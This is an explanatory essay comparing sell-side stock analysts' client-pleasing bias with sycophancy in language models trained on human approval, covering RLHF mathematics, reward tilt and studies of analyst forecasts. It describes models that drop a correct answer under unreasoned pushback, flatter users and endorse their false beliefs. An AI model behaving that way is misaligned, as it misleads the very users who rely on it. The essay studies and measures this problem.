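# Advice biased toward the client, as evidence about sycophancy in AI trained on human feedback

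## Background: paid advisers and models trained on approval

An AI model is sycophantic when it shifts its answers toward what the user believes or wants by more than the user's evidence justifies. Researchers study sycophancy mainly in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models partly on human approval. People compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. They may prefer an answer because it is correct or because it agrees with the person who asked.

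Human advisers worked under a similar arrangement long before AI models were trained on approval. Stock analysts, financial advisers and auditors often depend for pay or promotion on people who want a particular answer. The record for analysts is unusually complete, because each earnings forecast has a name, a date and a number, and the company later reports its actual earnings.

### What a sell-side analyst does

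A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage or investment bank and publishes forecasts and recommendations for investors. *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a guide for the public from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), distinguishes these analysts from buy-side analysts, who advise the fund that employs them and gain when their recommendations are good, and from independent analysts, who often sell reports by subscription. Unlike the other two, sell-side analysts often work for firms that do business with the companies the analysts study.

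The work yields two main products, earnings forecasts and stock recommendations. A forecast is an estimate of a company's profit, usually per share, for a coming quarter or year. A recommendation is advice to buy, hold or sell the stock, though firms have many other words for these grades and the same word can mean different things at different firms. Forecasts are easy to score once the company has reported its earnings, but recommendations are harder because a sound one can lose money for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

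Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), described how this research reached its readers in the 1990s. An analyst, typically a specialist in one industry, gathered information from a company's customers, suppliers and managers, used it to produce estimates and a recommendation, and presented these to fund managers and other clients. About two hours before the New York market opened, analysts briefed their firm's salespeople on a conference call, and the salespeople then telephoned the larger clients. Smaller clients might learn of a changed recommendation only when the printed report arrived in the post. A new buy recommendation typically raised the stock's price by 3% and doubled its trading volume that day.

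### Where the money comes from

Brokerages usually give the reports away, so other parts of the firm have to fund the research. One source of money is investment banking. A bank that underwrites an offering sells a company's new shares or bonds to investors for a fee, and according to the SEC guide, banking work can bring in more than commissions or research do. The issuer, the company whose securities the analyst covers, prefers favourable reports and can take its next offering to another bank. An affiliated analyst is one whose employer does, or did, investment banking business with the issuer.

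Michaely and Womack cited surveys of executives whose companies went public in the 1990s. About 75% of those executives named the research department's quality and its analyst's reputation as key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. Michaely and Womack also quoted an internal Morgan Stanley memo, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1992. The memo stated a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

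Brokerages also earn commissions when clients trade through them. A positive report tends to bring in more trades than a negative one, because any client can buy a stock, but only those who own it, or who will borrow it to sell short, can sell. Commissions therefore reward optimism, though they also slowly reward quality. In the 1990s, large clients regularly used one firm's ideas and traded through another, but over a quarter or a year they steered their commissions toward the firms whose research had helped them.

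Analysts also bring in money by arranging meetings between clients and company managers. Green, Jame and colleagues argued in *Investor Conferences and the Changing Nature of Analyst Research* (2011) that market forces and new regulations had shifted brokerage research away from forecasts and recommendations and toward such services. In their data, hosting investor conferences affected a broker's yearly share of trading about as much as analyst coverage did. The same researchers later reported in *Broker-hosted investor conferences* (2014) that hosts earned more commission revenue. One analyst interviewed in *stock analysts tell all* described how clients react when they hear that the analyst has just spent half an hour with senior management: "Their ears are just straight up." The need for access gives companies power over analysts even when no banking deal is in prospect, because a manager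 who dislikes a report can decline the next meeting.

### How banks set analysts' pay

According to Michaely and Womack, an analyst's pay at most brokerages in the 1990s depended on outside reputation and on revenue. Reputation came largely from a yearly poll by *Institutional Investor* magazine, which research directors consulted when they set pay. The poll asked more than 750 money managers and institutions to rank analysts on stock picking, earnings estimates, written reports and overall service. Only the first two criteria bear directly on accuracy.

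Underwriting was the revenue most visibly linked to analysts' pay and promotion. Analysts who helped win underwriting business could receive bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who did not, and at the largest banks, promotion from vice president to managing director tracked contributions to underwriting fees.

These descriptions rest partly on press reports and conversations with bankers. Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011), in *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?*, obtained one large bank's pay records for 1988 to 2005. Bonuses made up 46% of analysts' pay in 1990 and 84% in 2002. With other factors held constant, analysts the poll named "All-Stars" earned 61% more than unranked colleagues, and analysts earned about 7% more for each million dollars of underwriting fees from the stocks they covered. Part of the All-Star premium reflects existing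 differences between analysts, since gaining or losing the title changed the same analyst's pay by only 16%.

Groysberg and colleagues found no link between forecast accuracy and yearly pay, though analysts with large forecast errors were more likely to leave for a lower-status bank or drop out of the forecasting database. The All-Star poll asked clients which analysts had been "most helpful" to them, and after accounting for the client votes, the researchers found that the All-Star title added nothing to pay. The bank was paying for client approval, which it could turn into commissions. Results were similar at a second high-status bank, but the researchers warn against extending them to smaller brokerages. US rules from 2002 onward bar firms from tying an analyst's pay to specific banking deals, so the underwriting figures mainly describe an earlier period.

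### How models learn from approval

A language model is first trained to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large model given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with unrelated web text. After further training, a comparable model answered in two clear sentences. Much of that difference comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

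*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard method. The researchers, working at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors and carried out the training in three steps.

1. The contractors wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors, now acting as raters, ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt. The developers fitted a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score, to rankings on about 33,000 prompts.
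3. The language model generated answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. No person judged these answers.

Step 2 turns choices into numbers. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

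P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Step 3 has a brake. In the form that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse, training maximises

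average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

where the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes toward high-reward answers. With a small β the model stays near its starting point; with a large one it chases the score. Developers can also apply pressure without further training, by drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest score, in which case a larger N means more pressure.

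Neither formula contains a term for truth, but truth still influences training to a fair extent through the raters' choices, which don't reflect charm alone. The model that Ouyang and colleagues trained gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These comparisons cover the whole training process, including the imitation step, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to training on approval.

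Raters' other biases enter the fitted reward in the same way. If raters favour answers that affirm the user's view, the reward will favour agreement. Lambert points out that developers often don't think to cover such biases in the criteria they give raters, and that sycophancy is harder to detect and correct than, for example, a preference for long answers.

It also matters who the rater is. The OpenAI contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had written, so the rater was usually not the person with the mistaken belief. Today's preference data come from professional workforces and ordinary users, with AI models supplying some of the judgments. When users rate answers to their own questions, they are grading advice given to them, much as the money managers did in the *Institutional Investor* poll.

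RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also use verifiable rewards, which are based on a check of correctness rather than a person's opinion, such as a unit test for software or a proof checker for mathematics. Questions about a business plan or a quarrel with a friend usually have no such check, so approval remains the natural thing to measure.

### What counts as sycophancy

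*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of sycophancy. A user asked GPT-4 which country was the largest producer of rice in 2020, and the model correctly answered China. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", but offered no figure, source or argument. The model apologised, changed its answer to India, and attributed the new answer to official data.

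If the user had pasted in a production table from a credible agency, the model could reasonably have changed its answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge a revision by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. A model can reach a false answer from good evidence, or a true one by accepting a baseless assertion.

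Even an objection without reasons can be weak evidence that an answer is wrong. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayesian probability, the standard arithmetic for revising a belief, to separate sycophantic shifts from rational ones. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a model is 95% sure the answer is China, and that users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection should then lower the model's confidence to about 86%. That justifies some extra caution, but the model should still answer China, and the switch to India goes far beyond what the objection supports.

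Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a response is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue, the response moves toward it, and the movement damages the answer's grounding in evidence, for instance by dropping a needed correction. By this definition, a model that thanks the user for checking, explains where the confusion might come from and repeats that the answer is China is polite but not sycophantic. An answer can also be sycophantic without stating anything false, as when it praises a weak plan and leaves out the obvious objection. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia use a narrower measure, the rate at which a model endorses a user's false belief. This is much easier to count but excludes cases like the praise for a weak plan.

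### What the comparison can be asked to do

Bias in advisers rewarded for pleasing clients may be useful, though limited, evidence about models rewarded for pleasing people. In both settings, someone's approval is used as the measure of the advice's quality, often before the outcome is known. Affiliated analysts leaned toward their banks' clients, and Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the better predictors of which answer raters chose.

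The analogy between analysts and models is imperfect. An analyst knows who decides the bonus and can choose to slant a report. Training adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of scores, which can make the model sycophantic without any intention to please. An analyst may also please the issuer at the investor's expense, whereas a sycophantic model typically pleases the same person it misleads.

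Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave four recent models, two each from OpenAI and Anthropic, factual questions along with a user's wrong answer. They told the models either that the user would see the response or that only a private grader would. The wrong answer skewed the responses by a similar amount in both conditions. An analyst would have little reason to bias a note that no client or banker would read, so the result counts against the idea that the models tailor their answers to whoever will read them. It is weaker evidence about the effects of training, because a habit of giving users' claims too much weight, once instilled by approval, can persist without an audience. Both sets of instructions also said that only factual correctness would count, which may have weakened any tendency to please the user.

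Human studies therefore cannot establish how large the bias is in a given model or what mechanism produces it. They may still show which reward arrangements bend advice, how to tell a bias from an honest error, and what happened when regulators and firms tried to remove it. Someone designing or judging approval-based training first needs to identify who judges the answer, what they can see, and what they would like to hear. These details determine which human cases are close enough to use, since an analyst trying to win an underwriting client faces different pressures from one trying to win votes from fund managers. The next step is to measure the bias against a baseline that allows for justified changes of mind. It is worth choosing a remedy, such as a different judge, a later judgment or a reward for accuracy, only after that measurement. The last step is to check the result, including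 whether the bias has reappeared in other outputs or toward other judges.

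## How rewarding approval changes advice

To predict how a reward will bias advice, it helps to ask who grants the reward, what they want to hear, what they can check, and when they judge the advice. These questions apply equally to an adviser's bonus and an AI's training run.

The person who rewards the advice may not be the person who reads it. An affiliated analyst writes for investors, but the bank sets the analyst's bonus and earns fees from the issuer. In RLHF, raters reward the AI indirectly, through a reward model trained on their judgments.

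What a judge wants to hear may be fixed, as when an issuer wants optimism about its own shares, or it may depend on the judge's opinion. Sometimes the judge wants to hear something about themselves rather than agreement with a claim. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes a user who writes "I think I did something wrong". A model that replies that the user did nothing wrong contradicts the user's stated belief but can still flatter them. In an experiment from the same paper, people talked to a model about a real conflict from their past. The sycophantic version left them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they trusted it more. Users in that frame of mind would reward the flattery when rating the model.

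How well people can check advice depends on when they judge it. An investor can compare a forecast with reported earnings, but only after the quarter ends. Someone rating advice about a business plan usually has to decide right away, based only on the wording, the reasoning and their own knowledge.

| Adviser | Who grants the reward | What they want to hear | What they can check | When they judge |
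|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated analyst | The bank, which depends on the issuer's fees | Good news about the issuer | Tone at once, accuracy after earnings appear | Often around a deal |
| Analyst seeking poll votes | Fund managers | Useful ideas, perhaps support for their own positions | Past forecasts and recommendations | Once a year |
| Model rated by contractors | Contractors, through a reward model | Whatever their instructions and tastes favour | Facts they know or can look up | Soon after reading |
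| Model rated by its users | The users | Support for their beliefs, plans and conduct | Often little beyond what they already believe | Soon after reading |
| Model trained on unit tests | A program | No preference | Whether the code passes | As soon as the code runs |

### A judge with only an opinion to check against

An evaluator can cause conformity without enjoying agreement. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modelled firms that use subjective evaluation, in which a supervisor's judgment of the work replaces a measured result. In the model, the pressure to conform comes from the firm's need to motivate the worker to find good information.

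*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a basic case. A manager needs to estimate some number X, such as the best value for a design setting. A worker can study X to get an estimate S, which becomes more precise with effort. The manager has a rougher estimate, B. If nobody will ever learn more about X, the manager can reward effort only by paying the worker based on how close the worker's reported estimate is to B.

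This scheme works as long as the worker knows nothing about B except that it is an honest estimate of X. The worker's best guess at B is then the best guess at X, and careful research brings the report closer to B on average. The scheme fails when the worker can also find out what the manager thinks. Suppose the worker's research points to 4% and a colleague mentions that the manager expects about 10%. The worker now earns the most by moving the report from 4% toward 10%, and how far depends on how reliable the colleague is. If the manager announces the figure, the worker can copy it, and research adds nothing to the worker's pay.

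Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, even though they will then make less effort. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that this trade-off is avoidable, because an optimally designed contract can induce a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. Whether incentive pay leads to conformity therefore depends on how the firm calculates the pay.

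Nyman and Cummins reach a similar result in *Yes-Men in Tournaments* by studying employees who compete for a promotion. These employees become yes men when the supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives later. Those conditions correspond to the questions about what the judge wants to hear, and what the judge can check and when.

Overcoming Bias raises a good objection to Prendergast's account. A manager in this model should hide their opinion until the last moment, but managers surrounded by yes men typically make their opinions plain. They may want to display dominance, or their own bosses may take disagreement in the team as a sign of incompetence. Flattery in real offices therefore probably has several causes, and the model covers one of them.

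Chatbot users also tend to reveal their opinions early. A question that ends "I think the answer is Yes" gives the model the user's opinion before it starts on an answer. If the user then rates the answer with no independent way to check it, these are the conditions under which Prendergast's scheme fails completely. A user who knows the subject well, or who tests the answer before rating it, is a much better judge.

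### How much information survives a conflict of interest

Prendergast's worker leans toward what the manager believes, while an affiliated analyst has a reason to be too optimistic whatever the investor believes. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can still learn from an adviser when both know they want different things.

In the simplest version, the adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener chooses an action and wants it to equal that number, while the adviser wants it to equal the number plus b. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they wanted. The adviser's message does not directly affect either loss, and the listener cannot verify it.

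Precise reports cannot last under these conditions. If the listener believed each report, the adviser would add b to the number. A listener who expected that would subtract b, which would give the adviser a reason to add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains the number. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies and repairs errors in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

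Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, and together they must fit between 0 and 1. The largest possible number of intervals is therefore

−1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number

This allows seven intervals when b is 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. When b is 0.25 or more, there is only one interval, so the listener learns nothing.

In an invented example, an analyst knows how much a company will grow, somewhere between 0% and 10%, and wants clients to act on a figure 1.2 points too high. On a scale from 0 to 1, that bias is a b of 0.12, so two messages are possible. "Weak" covers growth from 0% to 2.6%, and "strong" covers everything above. Clients act on the midpoint of each range, 1.3% or 6.3%. If true growth is exactly 2.6%, the analyst would like clients to act on 3.8%, which is 2.5 points from either midpoint. Below that boundary the analyst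 prefers to say "weak" and above it "strong", so the analyst has no reason to lie. Clients lose detail, however, since "strong" covers almost three quarters of the range.

In the laboratory experiments reported in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders conveyed less information when the two sides' preferences were further apart, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But their messages were consistently more informative than the equilibrium in their theory allows.

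Language models overcommunicate too. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the adviser's role and stated the value of b in the prompt. They scored the messages from 0, for no information, to 1, for full revelation. When b was 0.12, the models averaged 0.82, compared with an equilibrium score of 0.18. That average excludes one model that often ignored the required format. The models mostly stated the true number plus b. Telling them to maximise their own payoff, instead of stressing honesty, made almost no difference.

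A listener who knows b can subtract it from such a report and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing, but a listener who does not know b is misled by the full amount. The researchers described the conflict of interest to the models, so the experiment does not show what happens when training rewards one kind of answer over many rounds.

### A weighted average

The difference between a fixed slant and a lean toward the client is easiest to see with numbers. The following example is an illustration, and the figures come from no study. An adviser's own estimate of a company's growth is 4%, and the client believes it will be 10%. The adviser gives a weight w to matching the client and 1 − w to their own estimate. With squared penalties for missing either target, the best report is the weighted average

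report = w × client's view + (1 − w) × own estimate

With w = 0.3, the report is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4% = 5.8%.

An adviser who always adds 1.8 points would also report 5.8%, so one report isn't enough to tell the two advisers apart. If the client expects 2% instead of 10%, the adviser with w = 0.3 reports 3.4%, while the one with the fixed slant still reports 5.8%. The first adviser's report falls by 2.4 points when the client's view falls by 8, a ratio of 0.3. The weight w is thus the slope of the report on the client's view, and anyone who can vary that view while holding everything else constant can measure w without knowing the truth.

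An adviser can shift every forecast toward the client's opinion and still have an average error, or forecast bias, of zero. Suppose one client expects growth of 10% and another expects −2%, and the adviser reports 5.8% to the first and 2.2% to the second. The reports average 4%, so if growth turns out to be 4%, the errors cancel. Forecast bias is a suitable measure for analysts whose issuers all want good news, but a poor one for a chatbot whose users disagree with one another.

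Some of the weight may be justified, because a client's opinion, like a user's objection, can be evidence. If this client's record justifies a weight of 0.1, an honest adviser would report 4.6%, and the remaining 1.2 points of the 5.8% are sycophancy.

The size of w depends on the client's ability to check the advice. If the client can check, which happens with probability q, the client waits for the outcome and pays more the closer the advice was to it. Otherwise, the client pays at once, and pays more the closer the advice is to the client's own view. With the same squared penalties, an adviser who cares only about expected pay chooses w = 1 − q. A 70% chance of a later check gives the w of 0.3 used above. With no chance of a check, w is 1 and the adviser repeats the client's view. Real advisers also care about their reputation and their conscience, so the formula exaggerates how readily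 they shift their advice toward the client's view.

### From reward to behaviour

Training can make a model sycophantic without any intention to please. Shapira and colleagues derived how far training moves a model toward endorsing users' false beliefs.

They start from the training objective described earlier, in which β sets the optimisation pressure. The ideal solution reweights every possible answer:

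new probability = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An answer becomes more likely if its weight e^(β × reward) is above that average and less likely if it is below.

Now give each answer to a question containing a false belief a 1 if it endorses the belief and a 0 if it does not. Shapira and colleagues prove that

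change in agreement rate = Cov(agreement, e^(β × reward)) / Z

If agreeing answers carry more weight on average than the starting model's other answers, the covariance between agreement and weight is positive, and training increases sycophancy. Training reduces sycophancy if the covariance is negative. The same reward can have either effect, depending on the question.

Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. Suppose also that raters shown one answer of each kind prefer the agreeing one 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 1, so correcting answers can be given a reward of 0 and agreeing answers a reward of 1.

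At β = 1, a correcting answer has a weight of 1 and an agreeing answer a weight of e, about 2.72. Z is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.72, or about 1.34. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.72 − 1), or about 0.275. Dividing it by Z gives an increase of about 20 percentage points, which raises the agreement rate from 20% to about 40%. At β = 2 the rate reaches about 65%, although raters still prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time. The final agreement rate can thus be well below or well above the raters' preference rate, depending on how hard the developers optimise.

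The starting rate matters as much as the pressure. The table compares this model with one that initially endorses the belief only 1% of the time, using the same formula and a reward gap of 1.

| Agreement before training | At β = 1 | At β = 2 | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |

A model that is already confident of the right answer rarely gives agreeing answers, so training has few to amplify. Shapira and colleagues note that this confidence can nearly eliminate the effect, but the last column shows that the protection holds only under moderate pressure. These values of β are meaningful only relative to the size of the gap, since doubling either has the same effect.

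When the pressure is weak, the direction of change depends only on the reward tilt, which is the average reward of answers that endorse a user's false belief minus the average reward of answers that correct it. A developer can estimate the tilt before training by scoring a batch of both kinds of answer with the reward model.

The same reasoning covers best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. The choice depends only on how the answers rank, so the size of the reward gap has no effect. In the extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, however narrowly, selection picks an agreeing answer whenever one appears. If the model agrees 20% of the time, the selected answer will be an agreeing one with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, with four draws and 97% with sixteen.

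### When biased raters produce a biased reward

Optimisation can amplify a bias, but the bias has to come from the reward. When the reward is verifiable, Shapira and colleagues regard a bias toward false beliefs as a fault in the check, since a correct unit test or proof checker would distinguish good answers from bad ones. A reward model trained on human preferences can be biased even if it fits those preferences perfectly, because the raters preferred the biased answers.

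Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting answer can create the reward tilt. For each such pair, if p is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% gives 0, 73% gives about 1, and 27% gives about −1. The average of these log-odds over all such pairs measures the raters' bias toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that this average equals the reward tilt if the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes the raters' choices.

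The fitted reward for agreement depends on how decisively agreeing answers win or lose, as well as how often they win. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are mild endorsements, which raters prefer to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% endorse something dangerous, and raters prefer those only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons. In log-odds, a 60% preference is about 0.41 and a 1% preference is about −4.60. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the fitted reward is slightly lower for agreement than for correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur however large the majority for agreement, as long as it is not unanimous.

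Even when the tilt is negative, stronger pressure can make a model agree more often. In the example just given, very weak pressure slightly lowers the agreement rate, but at β = 1 a model that started at 20% ends up at about 25%. Training almost eliminates the dangerous endorsements, which were already rare, and increases the mild ones, which score higher than the corrections. Shapira and colleagues warn more generally that the highest-scoring answers come to dominate as β grows, so an initial rise or fall in agreement can reverse. A developer who plans to optimise hard therefore needs the whole distribution of scores for each kind of answer, because the average alone can mislead.

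Real raters also make choices that no single set of scores can reproduce. For example, they may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which the raters' average log-odds favoured agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards favoured correction by 0.07. They also prove that if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error in the fitted model's predictions, the rewards must tilt in the same direction as the bias.

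Raters may prefer agreement for two reasons. They may find a supportive answer kinder to the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. Raters who do share the belief may choose the answer that looks right to them, as Prendergast's manager does. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second effect is strongest when users rate answers to their own questions.

The two explanations call for different fixes. Giving raters better knowledge of the facts would help if they share the mistake, but might do little if they know the answer is wrong and prefer its tone. The same mathematics applies in both cases, and it can be used to derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification.

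### How common is the tilt?

The theorems show what follows from a tilt, but not how often one occurs. Shapira and colleagues measured the frequency using factual questions from existing tests, whose designers had added a tentative suggestion or challenge from a user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure."

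For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to put factual accuracy first. Public reward models, which other developers had trained on human preferences, then scored all the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers supporting the user's view had the higher average score. This share was similar across the question sets and across three reward models that differed more than tenfold in size. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer without giving a reason.

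The reward favoured correction on most prompts, which fits the earlier evidence that training on approval can improve truthfulness overall. An average over all questions could therefore hide a large minority on which the reward encourages the error.

The 30–40% figure is only a rough guide to the size of the problem. The instruction to support the user may also have made the prose warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have scored that style as well as the agreement. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt asked for the model's favourite colour, and agreeing with the user's suggestion of blue is not a factual error. The reward models were also public ones with at most about 7 billion parameters, whereas commercial developers often use much larger ones trained on private data.

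The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They split the prompts into positive-tilt and negative-tilt groups and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, which had no instruction to agree with or correct the user. As N increased, the selected answer endorsed the user's view more often on the positive-tilt prompts and less often on the negative-tilt ones, as the theory predicts.

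The selected answers came from a different model than the answers used to measure the reward model's bias, so the bias was not limited to that first set of answers. But the researchers used the same reward model to measure the bias and to select the answers, so some agreement between the two results was likely. The experiment supports the claim that a biased reward leads to sycophantic answers. It does not test whether biased raters lead to a biased reward, because the researchers did not vary who the raters were or what they believed.

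Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from a learned reward, and found it more sycophantic afterward. They compared only one pair of models and did not repeat the training with the tilt removed from the reward.

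## Measuring bias in human advisers

A researcher can ask a language model the same question many times and change only the user's stated opinion. Researchers can't rerun a stock analyst's career with one thing changed, so they look for comparisons in records of forecasts, recommendations, share prices and job moves. Each comparison rules out some innocent explanations of apparent bias but not others.

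### Forecasts against outcomes

The simplest measure is forecast bias, the average of forecast minus reported earnings, which is above zero when analysts are too optimistic. Averaging the size of each miss, without its sign, measures accuracy, and the two measures can rank analysts differently. For example, an analyst who overestimates earnings per share by $0.05 in each of four quarters is biased, but is more accurate than an unbiased analyst who is $0.20 too high twice and $0.20 too low twice.

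Checking forecasts against outcomes requires no comparison group, so it can reveal an error that the whole profession shares, but it doesn't show why the error arose. An unexpected recession, for example, makes honest forecasts look too optimistic. The outcomes may also be unreliable. Michaely and Womack cite evidence that managers inflate reported earnings just before selling new shares.

The measured bias in analysts' earnings forecasts depends heavily on when the analysts made them. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, cite several earlier studies in which forecasts were too high on average. Agrawal and Chen (2012), in *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality*, took each analyst's last forecast for a quarter and found that the median was slightly too low, by about 1.3 cents on a $50 share. Ignoring direction, the median error was about 5.5 cents.

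Published forecasts can also be too high on average even when every analyst is honest. McNichols and O'Brien argued in 1997 that analysts choose to cover companies they already like. Suppose three analysts honestly expect a company to earn $1.90, $2.00 and $2.10 per share, and it earns $2.00. If the analyst who expects $1.90 decides not to cover the stock, the two published forecasts average $2.05. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) set out to test this explanation in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*

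To score recommendations, researchers use the stock's later return, usually minus the return on similar stocks, and they need a large sample.

### Analysts who cover the same stock

A second design compares affiliated and unaffiliated analysts who are forecasting the same number. In its basic form, the regression is

forecast = stock effect + β × affiliated + controls + error

The variable "affiliated" is 1 if the analyst's employer does banking business with the issuer and 0 otherwise. The stock effect is a separate constant for each company and quarter. It accounts for anything that affects all the company's analysts that quarter, such as a recession or an accounting surprise. The controls account for differences between the analysts, such as their experience and how old their forecasts are. β is the average remaining gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts.

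In an invented example, a company earns $2.00 per share after unaffiliated analysts forecast $2.10 and affiliated analysts forecast $2.20. β is therefore $0.10, although the affiliated forecast was $0.20 too high. The stock effect absorbs the other $0.10 because both groups made that error. Unaffiliated analysts may also want trading commissions, the managers' cooperation or the issuer's next banking deal. If those incentives had raised their forecast to $2.20, β would be zero and the regression would show no bias. Comparing one chatbot with another trained on similar ratings could likewise miss sycophancy that both share.

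Michaely and Womack applied this kind of comparison to recommendations for 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. Under the rules then, underwriters could not comment on a new company's value until 25 days after the offering. In the first two months, analysts at the lead underwriters issued 75 new buy recommendations and analysts at all other brokerages issued 50, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of 50% more. Over the full first year, the totals were much closer, at 112 and 102.

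The count is weak evidence of bias, because issuers expect the lead underwriter to cover the stock and some early recommendations may have been deserved. The returns are stronger evidence. The table gives average returns minus those of similarly sized companies.

| Period | Lead underwriter recommended buying | Another brokerage recommended buying |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
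| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to a year later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters tended to recommend stocks that had been falling, which is when an issuer most wants help. Investors seem to have discounted the underwriters' advice somewhat, though the difference in the three-day reaction could be due to chance. The gap in returns after a year was 18.4 percentage points, so investors did not discount the advice enough. The gap was still 15.5 points after Michaely and Womack controlled for company size, industry and the timing of the recommendation.

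One possible explanation is that underwriters employed worse analysts. Michaely and Womack tested this by comparing each bank's recommendations of new stocks it had underwritten with its recommendations of new stocks other banks had underwritten. At 12 of 14 banks, the recommended stocks did better when another bank had underwritten them. This result also counts against the idea that underwriters know more about the companies whose shares they sell. A bank investigates a company before selling its shares, which could give its analysts an advantage over outsiders, but then their recommendations should have done better on the bank's own offerings.

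### When the size of the conflict makes no difference

If conflicts of interest bias advice, larger conflicts should bias it more. Agrawal and Chen tested this with the accounts that US brokerages file with the SEC. Instead of a yes-or-no variable for affiliation, they used the percentages of the employer's revenue that came from investment banking and from trading commissions. Affiliation may be a result of the analyst's enthusiasm as well as a cause of it, whereas one analyst's forecasts can hardly change the revenue mix of a whole firm.

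The sample had more than 170,000 quarterly earnings forecasts from about 3,000 analysts between 1994 and 2003. Neither the bias nor the accuracy of these forecasts was related to either percentage. The result was the same for technology stocks and for the boom of the late 1990s, where the pressure was supposedly greatest.

Analysts at firms that relied more on commissions did, however, give higher forecasts of long-term growth, which cover the next three to five years. In a companion paper, Agrawal and Chen found that analysts with larger conflicts of either kind also issued more favourable recommendations. They suggest that concern for their reputation keeps analysts honest about the coming quarter, because the company will soon publish the actual figure. Few clients will check a five-year growth forecast five years later. This fits the earlier weighted-average example, in which the adviser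 leans less toward the client as the chance of a later check rises.

The finding of no effect is limited because the percentages only roughly measure the pressure on any one forecast. A bank may earn most of its revenue from underwriting and still expect no deal with a particular company. The regression also compares analysts with one another, so it would miss any optimism or pessimism they all shared. The finding is still good evidence that a conflicted employer does not bias everything its analysts publish. Anyone who tested only quarterly forecasts would have concluded that the conflict was harmless.

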